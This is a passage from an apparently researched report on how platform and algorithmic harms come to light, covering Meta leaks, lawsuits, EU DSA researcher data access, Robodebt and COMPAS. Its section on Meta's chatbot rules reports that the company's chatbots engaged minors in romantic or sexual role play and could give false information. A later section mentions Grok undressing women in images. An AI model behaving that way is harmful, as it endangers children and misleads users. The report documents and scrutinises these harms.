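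Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but would not give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Without the corrected figure, outsiders cannot tell how accurate the $16 billion figure is. The evidence about Meta's choices is firmer because it does not depend on the exact total. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year. That was about $135 million, which would have been far below the scam revenue even if the 10.1% estimate was several times too high. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

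The stories led to political and legal pressure. Two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and California's Santa Clara County sued in May 2026. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that in October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over the scams, in a complaint that cites Reuters' reporting. Meta called the suit unfounded and said it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year and expanded advertiser verification.

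### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and gave examples of acceptable lines for romantic role play with a minor. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

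The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role play with users of all ages. Such a test cannot show whether a chatbot is malfunctioning or doing what its makers allow. The rules showed which it was, which is why the software developer Willison (2025) described such documents as some of the best available guides to how AI systems can be expected to behave. But the rules could not show how often children had these conversations.

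Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Stone said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. "Erroneous" is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved the document, although they may not all have read every example in its 200 pages. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Rules that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults stayed in place, according to the stories that the Pulitzer Prizes collected. Meta declined to release the revised version, so outsiders could not check the changes.

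Reuters gave no date for the rules. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), a US senator demanded every draft and version and asked how long the policies had been in effect. Messages released in a lawsuit five months later supplied some of the missing dates.

### How reporters check a leak

Reporters usually begin by comparing leaked documents with one another and with public records. They check names, dates and project titles with current and former employees, then ask the company for comment before publishing. The company's reply can confirm that a document is real, as it did with the chatbot rules. In his published replies on scam adverts, Stone disputed what the documents meant but did not call them forgeries.

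Horwitz also tested what the documents described. In November 2025 he told agencies that resold Meta's advertising space that he wanted to run banned adverts, and they took his money. His adverts promised a 10% weekly return. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He told those who replied that he was a reporter. The test confirmed that scammers could advertise through these agencies, but one reporter's purchase can't show how many did. After the test, Meta removed its public directory of partner agencies and said it was reviewing the programme.

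A genuine document can still mislead, because leakers copy what they can reach and what worries them, and may leave reassuring results behind. Staff may also exaggerate a problem to get a bigger budget, and a proposal may never become policy. One note on the Chinese adverts from late 2024 recorded that the enforcement team had been "asked to pause" following an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Reuters could not find out what Zuckerberg had said. After publication, Stone told Reuters that Zuckerberg had ordered teams to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, and Reuters added this to the story. The note is only weak evidence of Zuckerberg's instructions, though it is good evidence that the team stopped work.

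Companies select documents too. After the Journal's story on teenage girls, Facebook released two of its slide decks with notes that played down the findings. Readers could still see the questions and sample sizes, which a quoted sentence leaves out. A conclusion is more reliable when documents from different teams support it, as with Meta's estimates of scam advertising.

### Evidence from lawsuits

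A leak requires an employee willing to risk their career, though some state AI laws now protect people who report dangers. Lawsuits can produce the same evidence, but more slowly. In the United States, each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The company hands over the files itself, so their authenticity is rarely in doubt. Discovery can also produce documents that no leaker has seen.

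The public does not see most of this material at first. Courts usually let companies mark documents as confidential, and a document becomes public only when a judge unseals a filing that quotes it or a lawyer uses it at trial. Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. The lawyers who quote the documents are trying to win, so selection bias remains a problem.

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over sexual material and propositions that children received on Facebook and Instagram. On 26 January 2026, a filing in that case disclosed staff messages about Meta's chatbot companions, which the company had released in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that represented people under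 18. In March 2024, one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that Zuckerberg had decided against them.

None of the messages came from Zuckerberg, so the evidence of his views is second-hand. Another message, from February 2024, recorded that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults using under-18 chatbots for romance. Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking" and said that even the documents it had chosen showed that Zuckerberg wanted these limits. The messages are strong evidence that safety staff gave a warning, but weaker evidence that Zuckerberg approved the conduct they warned about. A few days before the filing became public, Meta withdrew its chatbot companions from teenagers until it could build a new version.

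Discovery also uncovered research on cause and effect. A November 2025 filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms described "Project Mercury", a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project, and Stone later said its method was flawed. One possible flaw is that participants knew they had stopped and may have expected to feel better. The study was still closer to causal evidence than the Instagram surveys, and Meta had it a year before Raychoudhury pointed out that those surveys did not measure cause. It concerned Facebook users in general, so it does not settle the effect of Instagram on teenage girls.

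The states' main case against Meta shows how long discovery can take. According to Newsday (2026), the states' investigation followed press reports that began with the Journal's in 2021. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had deliberately designed features to addict children and had hidden the harm from the public. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, almost five years after the Facebook Files. The leak helped start the investigation that led to discovery, so discovery did not replace the leak in this case.

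The jury heard testimony for only about a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that the witnesses included Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and current and former employees who had studied how teenagers used Meta's safety tools. Lawyers also expected to call Zuckerberg, but Meta settled on 26 August. It agreed to pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. The judge approved the deal the same day, after raising concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege, which protects communications with lawyers (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

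The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out its main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., also under a parent's control;
- no counts of likes and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
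- the option of a feed that is not personalised.

Meta must also pay closer attention to users' ages and accept an independent auditor, who will have wide access to information and may take concerns to the attorneys general. That access would make the auditor an insider who can report to outsiders. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, told the Associated Press that the agreement had "a big problem in that it allows Meta to define harm". If he is right, the auditor could check whether Meta keeps its promises and still miss a harm that Meta's definition leaves out.

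Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, quotes Holly Grosshans of the campaign group Common Sense Media, who welcomed many of the protections but would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could hear more about what Meta knew and when. Other cases could still reveal more, because New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the deal and individuals and school districts can continue their suits. The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that about 2,400 cases were before the federal court in California in May 2026. In a separate case in March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child.

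### The two parts of the delay

The table counts from the earliest internal knowledge that a published document or account has revealed. Staff may have known sooner.

| Harm | Onset | Internal knowledge | Public knowledge | Onset to internal | Internal to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake likes in Honduras | By June 2018 | August 2018 | July 2019 (the network); September 2020 (Facebook's delay) | About 2 months or more | 11 months; 25 months |
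| Facebook's ranking change | January 2018 | By April 2019 | September 2021 | Up to 15 months | At least 29 months |
| Instagram and body image | Unknown | 2019 | September 2021 | Unknown | 20–32 months |
| Facebook use and low mood | Unknown | 2020 | November 2025 | Unknown | About 5–6 years |
| Surge in scam adverts | Unknown | 2022 | November 2025 (Meta's records) | Unknown | 34–46 months |
| Chatbots' sexual role play with minors | Early 2024 | January 2024 (warning) | April 2025 (behaviour); August 2025 (rules); January 2026 (warning) | None | 15 months; 19 months; 24 months |

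Where both parts of the delay can be estimated, most of it came after the operator knew. The chatbot case has no delay before that point because safety staff raised the danger at about the time of release, before anyone could have counted the harm. For scam adverts, the last column measures how long Meta's assessment stayed private. The public already knew that the scams existed. In February 2024, Singapore's police reported that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram.

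It is often unclear when a harm began, because a slide shows when a researcher asked about it, which may be years later. Instagram launched in 2010 and the body image slide dates from 2019, but neither date shows when girls began to feel worse.

These cases probably understate how long companies keep such knowledge private. The table includes a harm only if documents about it have been leaked or released in court. It therefore omits any harm that a company learned of in 2019 and still keeps secret, even though the company has already kept it secret for longer than most of the harms listed.

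## Researcher access required by EU law

Leaks and lawsuits reveal only what an employee copied or a court ordered released, often years later. Researchers would rather get the data they need while a harm is still happening, but for most of social media's history they could do so only if the company agreed. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now gives them a legal right to platform data, a right that *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes as the first of its kind.

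### Access by agreement

Before the DSA, researchers either worked in a legal grey zone or depended on the platforms, according to Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Facebook made the most ambitious voluntary offer in April 2018, a month after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The company agreed to share data through Social Science One, a new body run by academics, and to have no veto over what researchers published.

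The main dataset did not arrive until February 2020, because Facebook spent nearly two years working out how to protect users' privacy. It covered about 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with the numbers of people who had viewed, clicked and shared each one. Facebook added random noise to these numbers so that nobody could work out what an individual had done.

Researchers can allow for noise of a known size, but the data also had a fault they did not know about. In September 2021 Facebook told them that the American figures left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. These users probably see and share different links from everyone else, so studies that used the figures to describe Americans in general might be wrong. The fault had gone unnoticed for 19 months. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it only because he could compare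 the figures with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published in August, and the two did not match.

Facebook kept closer control of its next large project. In August 2020 it announced that a team of outside academics would study its effect on that year's US election. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the papers, but Facebook's staff ran the analyses of individual users' data. The first four papers came out in July 2023, almost 33 months after the election. Michael Wagner, an academic the project had invited to observe it, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the company had set much of the agenda.

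One of the four papers, which reported Guess and colleagues' chronological-feed experiment, also found that the algorithmic feed contained less material from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to suppress misinformation, and that these overlapped with the experiment. The algorithmic feed therefore probably contained less misinformation than it did at other times. Guess and colleagues stood by their results. Random assignment makes the comparison valid for those weeks, but the comparison can't show how Facebook's ordinary algorithm treated misinformation.

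Companies could also end voluntary access at any time. Twitter withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### The rights in Article 40

Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, researchers ask a company for data that is publicly accessible on its service, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), they ask a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for data that the company does not make public. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal demand known as a reasoned request. Both provisions apply only to the services that the European Commission has designated as very large, of which there are about 25. These now include ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine.

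The table combines information from *Article 40 DSA*, a guide by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for Article 40(4).

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service | Non-public data the company holds |
| Who qualifies | Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data | The same, but they must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge |
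| Purpose | Research that helps to detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU | The same, and research on how well companies reduce those risks |
| Who decides | The company | The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend if it gives reasons |
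| Company's grounds for objecting | The applicant does not meet the conditions | The company does not have the data, or sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information |
| Mediation | None | Voluntary, for up to 40 working days, at the company's expense |

A civil society group can count as a research organisation if it carries out scientific research in support of a public interest mission. Journalists and independent researchers who aren't affiliated with a research organisation can't use Article 40(4), but they can request public data. Applicants for either type of access can live outside the EU.

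The European Commission's examples of non-public data would fill many of the gaps that other methods leave. Records of what individual users saw would show how many people a harm had reached. The results of A/B tests, in which a company gives a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with the rest, could show whether the feature caused the harm. Logs of changes to moderation systems could help to establish when the harm began.

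Applicants must describe the data they want, which is hard for people who have never seen the company's databases. Companies therefore have to publish catalogues of the data they hold. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called these catalogues underdeveloped and superficial in a keynote that Bruns recorded in September 2026. Researchers may request data that the catalogue omits, but they must first work out that it exists.

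The DSA does not define "publicly accessible", the term used in Article 40(12). An analysis published by Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, argued for a broad reading because uncertainty could deter the research that the law was meant to encourage. Meanwhile, the companies have set their own definitions. Meta has changed its definition three times since it launched its research interface, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026).

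### How X handled requests for public data

X has become the main test of Article 40(12). On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined it €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for failing to give researchers public data, and the rest was for X's blue checkmarks and advertising library. The details became public on 28 January 2026, when the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives, which regarded the fine as censorship, published a partly redacted copy of the decision.

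X's duties began on 28 August 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that for the next five months X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked on the requests part-time. It sometimes left applicants without an answer for more than a month, but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

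X also rejected applicants on grounds that are not in Article 40(12). Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who wants to study attempts to manipulate elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher lived outside the EU, that the project studied misuse of X rather than how X worked, and that it was not exclusively about the EU. The Commission rejected all three arguments. It also decided that X could not require an institutional affiliation or charge researchers. X gave approved researchers the same data it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month, which makes it hard to argue that the data was too sensitive to share.

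The ruling on scraping may be the most useful part of the decision for detecting harm. X's terms of service prohibited scraping, but the Commission ruled that a platform may not use its terms to stop qualified researchers from collecting public data themselves. These researchers do not need permission in advance, because waiting for it could cause undue delay. X can still block a scraper it notices, and the researcher must then show that they qualify.

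A platform's refusal can stop an investigation. In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch asked X for data on undressing apps. X refused, saying the application did not show a connection to systemic risks in the EU, although the DSA's list of those risks includes gender-based violence. According to Marsh, X had rejected many other requests in the same words. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to X's staff, but received no answer. Apple and Google gave AlgorithmWatch app store data for the same project with little difficulty.

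AlgorithmWatch made this request a month after the first press report that Grok was undressing women in images on X. The project concerned other tools, so its data might not have revealed the Grok images. But a group looking for this kind of abuse would have been collecting posts from X for months before the surge in Grok's images that winter.

Researchers who are refused access can complain to a regulator, but the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that the Commission does not rule on individual cases and looks only for a pattern of breaches. Researchers can also sue. In February 2025 two German non-profits, Democracy Reporting International (DRI) and the Society for Civil Rights, took X to court for data on the coming German election. Less than 72 hours later, a Berlin court ordered X to provide the data, Euronews (2025) reported. DRI eventually lost because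 the court found it had waited too long to bring an urgent claim.

DRI tried again before Hungary's 2026 election, this time setting X strict deadlines. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give it public data without quotas until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, who work for the two groups, describe three important points in the ruling:

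- Article 40(12) gives researchers a right that they can enforce in court themselves.
- Organisations can hold this right as well as individuals.
- Researchers can sue where they are based, and do not have to go to Ireland, where litigation is expensive.

The ruling does not bind other German courts, though in practice they often follow higher courts. It came early enough for DRI to study the last weeks of the campaign. The Commission's case against X could not have achieved this, because the fine came more than 27 months after X's duties began.

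Cook and Chan report that X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court and that the Commission has said it is ready to defend its decision there. Under a plan that the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026, X has also promised to process applications faster, stop charging for access and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

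Bekavac and Palmieri identify two gaps in the plan. X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and it has not promised to stop blocking scrapers by technical means. They warn that an auditor could confirm that X has an application form and a fee waiver without checking whether the data is complete. They propose comparing what the interface supplies with what users see, as Bekavac and Mayer did for Instagram and TikTok.

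The Commission has also examined other platforms' compliance with Article 40(12). It accepted binding commitments from AliExpress in June 2025, and that October it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok did not give researchers adequate access to public data. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports figures from the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German project that collects researchers' reports on their applications. TikTok approved about three quarters of the reported applications, and X rejected about three quarters. Acceptance rates alone would therefore not have revealed the problem at TikTok. The figures also depend on which researchers chose to report.

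### An application for TikTok's internal data

Article 40(4) should have taken effect on 17 February 2024. AlgorithmWatch applied that day for data about the use of chatbots before the European Parliament elections in June. But the procedure did not exist until the end of October 2025, more than 16 months after the elections, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*

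The online portal for applications opened on 28 October 2025, and Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied that day. They wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok apparently gave some candidates an unfair advantage. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes what happened.

The team consisted of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for three kinds of non-public data: records of people sharing videos outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and the internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules. They wanted to measure the risks from paid political content and see how TikTok applied its rules to that content.

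Researchers can apply to the regulator in their home country or in the country where the company has its EU base, which for TikTok is Ireland. The team applied to the Dutch regulator, which made a non-binding initial assessment and passed the application to the Irish regulator for a decision under Irish law.

The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. It found that the team had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved their affiliation, shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They also had not justified the amount of data and the period it covered, or explained how they would publish their results without exposing personal data.

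The applicants worked full time at universities, so their affiliation should have been easy to prove. But they had sent documents in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They also had little guidance to work from. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported that the regulator published its guidance on 20 February, the day after the refusal.

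If the regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a reasoned request setting the date and conditions for access. TikTok would have had 15 days to ask for changes, and might have argued that its internal guidelines were confidential. Commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, so the regulator could have told TikTok to let the team read the guidelines on a secure system that prevented copying.

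The regulator has 15 days to decide on such an objection. A company that disagrees with the decision has five working days to ask for mediation, which must start within 20 working days of the request and end within 40 more. The regulator does not have to take part, and if mediation fails, its decision stands. Even if the regulator does not extend its deadline and nobody goes to court, the process can take up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, from the application to the end of mediation.

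The researchers would then have received the data, or access to it on a secure system, along with documentation of its contents. TikTok could not have restricted which software they used to analyse it. But they could have used the data only for the approved project, and could not have shown it to other researchers or to the reviewers of their papers. Anyone who finds signs of a different harm in such data must apply again to investigate that harm.

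### The record since the portal opened

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and the applications' subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

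Weller said on 16 September that regulators had still not approved any of the 49 applications. The usual limit of 80 working days had passed for all of them by then, so each applicant must have been refused, withdrawn or waited past the limit. No approval appears to have become public since. Any approval should become public soon after it is granted, because regulators must publish a summary of every reasoned request on the portal.

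In the first week of the new procedure, AlgorithmWatch requested non-public data under Article 40(4) about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. It asked how many people still visited websites after reading them. AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, and reports that it already has access to non-public data under Article 40(4) are wrong, at least for the period up to mid-September. The mistake may come from the app-store data that Apple and Google did provide, which was public data under Article 40(12).

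Regulators share the work very unevenly. Ireland decides on applications for 15 of the 25 services that the Commission had designated by September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025). Researchers must apply separately for each platform, so studying one election on four platforms may require four applications to the same regulator.

### Strict vetting and slow answers

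Supporters of strict vetting argue that the data is sensitive, since a record of everything a person has watched or liked can reveal their politics, health or sexuality. Unlike people who donate their records, users whose data a company hands over under Article 40(4) usually have no say. Such data has also been misused before, when Cambridge Analytica obtained data originally collected through an academic's app.

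Approvals also have to survive legal challenges. A company that believes a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal in Ireland as soon as it receives the reasoned request, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson. If a court overturned an early approval because of poor paperwork, later applicants could suffer. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely accept this view even though the regulator refused them. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start. They write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if access to such data came without strict safeguards.

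The counterargument is that this access is slow. The TikTok team applied 11 months after Romania's election, and the regulator refused nearly 15 months after it. Even if an application goes smoothly, the company receives a request only after about 16 weeks, whereas AI Forensics published its analysis of Grok's images within about a week of the surge. The service can also change while researchers wait. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily found AI Overviews that named the wrong German chancellor, but by late October Google was showing fewer summaries on political topics. Google may have been responding to a complaint from AlgorithmWatch and other groups.

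Privacy justifies close checks on how researchers store data and who can see it, but not losing 16 weeks partly over the language of an employment document. Irish law already allows a quicker solution. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the current text of the statute that governs these applications, lets the regulator ask for missing information before it decides. Weller said regulators now go through several rounds of questions with applicants, which should prevent some avoidable refusals but also takes time.

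Even a well-run procedure would be too slow for researchers to be the first to detect most harms through it. They also have to explain which risk they are studying and which data they need, so they must already suspect something. Article 40(4) is better suited to following up a harm that test accounts, donated records or scraping have already revealed. Researchers could then use internal data to find out how many people it affected, what caused it and when it began, which would still be valuable to know a year later.

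### Harms found so far

No researcher had received data under Article 40(4) by mid-September 2026, 31 months after it should have taken effect, so the provision had not revealed any harms.

It is also hard to name a harm that researchers first documented with company data obtained under Article 40(12). Many researchers now use TikTok's and Meta's interfaces, so some may have made such a discovery without much notice. The clearest results so far concern access itself, such as which posts and data fields are missing from those interfaces. AlgorithmWatch's first tests with the app-store data suggested that the most obvious undressing apps were hard to find in the stores, a reassuring but limited result.

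Article 40(12) has been more useful to researchers who collect data themselves. Solarova and colleagues relied on it to justify the test accounts that revealed targeted promotion to minors on TikTok. However, neither the Commission's ruling on scraping nor the Berlin judgment settles whether the provision covers fake accounts.

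## Finding harm in systems that decide about people

The DSA's access rights don't cover the software that a benefits office, bank, hospital or court uses to decide about people, and most other outside methods don't work well there either. These systems have no public feed to scrape, and anyone who submitted a fake welfare claim to test an agency would probably be committing fraud.

The people affected may not know that software was involved. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn. Pittsburgh had experimented with predictive policing software for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Jordan's government refuses to publish the poverty indicators that its software uses to allocate cash assistance.

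Even people who know about the software see only their own result. An American bank must give a rejected applicant its main reasons, but it doesn't have to list similar applicants it accepted. Someone whose benefits fall can't easily tell whether the mistake is hers, a clerk's or one that affects 100,000 other people. Outsiders therefore need a way to collect many decisions. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments that showed how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.

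### Complaints and courts: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had received welfare payments. The payments depended on recipients' income in each fortnight, which they reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a court judgment, describes how the scheme took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a longer period. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported, and they did not explain the difference, Centrelink raised a debt.

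A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives the full benefit for the other half. Her employer's tax return gives her earnings as $26,000 and wrongly shows her as employed all year.

| Each fortnight | Working (13 fortnights) | Unemployed (13 fortnights) |
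|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $50 |
| Alleged overpayment | – | $450 |

The alleged debt is 13 × $450 = $5,850, or $6,435 with the 10% penalty that Centrelink often added. She owes nothing, and the debt appears only because averaging moved earnings from fortnights when she claimed no benefit into fortnights when she did. Averaging can also favour the recipient. If she had earned the $26,000 while claiming benefits and had hidden it, the true overpayment would have been $6,500, and averaging would have understated it by $650.

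Centrelink had long used averaging, but its guidelines allowed this only after staff had tried every other way to find the actual income. Staff could require employers to supply payroll records, and investigated about 20,000 cases a year. The new scheme made former recipients find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left six years earlier. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the government expected the scheme to handle 783,000 cases in 2016–17.

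The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, dates the first pilot to April 2015. Staff averaged incomes by hand under the new rules from 1 July 2015, so the harm started more than a year before the fully automated version began in September 2016.

Complaints came quickly once the software was sending letters in bulk. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received 331 about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. That was few compared with the 126,571 debt notices the automated system had sent in 2016, but the complaints contained evidence that only the recipients had. Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, published five cases in which Centrelink had recalculated a debt after the person objected. Together, the debts fell from $16,211 to $1,210, and two fell to zero.

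People who complain are more likely than others to have been charged wrongly, so the five cases can't establish an error rate. Critics cited the roughly 20% of people who turned out to owe nothing after they responded to the first letter. Glenn rightly objected that this was not an error rate either, because those people had received only a query. The figure also left out people who never replied and whose debts nobody checked. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how often averaging would overstate debts. He suggested that it test a large sample.

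Glenn nevertheless judged the debts accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. His judgment missed the main problem, because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown many of the debts to be wrong. His report recommended clearer letters and more help for vulnerable people, but did not question whether the debts were legal.

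According to Murphy, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017. The government did not change the scheme or appeal to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. The tribunal did not publish first-level welfare decisions, so one person's win did little to help others with the same problem.

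Centrelink's robo-debt practice ended only after a test case. Deanna Amato learned of her $2,754 debt only after Centrelink had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87, because it had sent eight letters to an old address. After she sued, Centrelink asked her former employer and bank for records and found that she had been overpaid $1.48. The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reported on 6 September that Centrelink had wiped her debt. It had already cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt in an earlier test case. An agency can delay a ruling on its method for years by cancelling the debt of each person who sues.

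Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) gives the last steps in Amato's case. Her lawyers filed their arguments on 11 November 2019. On 19 November the press reported that the government would stop relying on averaging alone. The government conceded on 25 November that her debt was unlawful, and the court made orders to that effect two days later. The orders came almost 53 months after the scheme began and more than 31 months after Glenn's report. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million.

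Officials had received a warning before the scheme started. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that government lawyers doubted the legality of averaging in late 2014. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal to Cabinet said it would not, and did not mention averaging. The Commission also found that officials had obtained Glenn's report by deception.

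The recipients' lawyers had no access to many of these documents when Murphy approved a $112 million settlement in 2021, and he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Commission's documents supported a new claim that some officials had known this or had recklessly ignored the possibility, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved up to $475 million in further compensation. Individual complaints had exposed the faulty arithmetic, but only an inquiry with legal powers revealed what the government knew.

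A related error also received little attention during the scrutiny of Robodebt. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes "income apportionment", in which the agency spread earnings over two or more benefit fortnights when it was unclear when the person had earned them. The law did not allow this either. The practice had begun by 2003 and lasted until 2020, much longer than Robodebt, but it was harder for recipients to notice sums moved between neighbouring fortnights.

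### Public records: the COMPAS risk score

Public-records laws let outsiders ask an agency for documents and data it already holds. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, used Florida's law to study COMPAS, a product made by Northpointe. COMPAS rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime on a scale from 1 to 10, based on the person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, which does not ask about race. Broward County had used COMPAS since 2008 to help decide whom to release before trial.

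The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched more than 7,000 people to court records to see who had been charged with a new crime within two years. They published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) on 23 May 2016, along with their method and data. The table uses their definition of "higher risk", a score of 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
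| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Charged with a new crime | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not charged again (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those charged again (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Charged again, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

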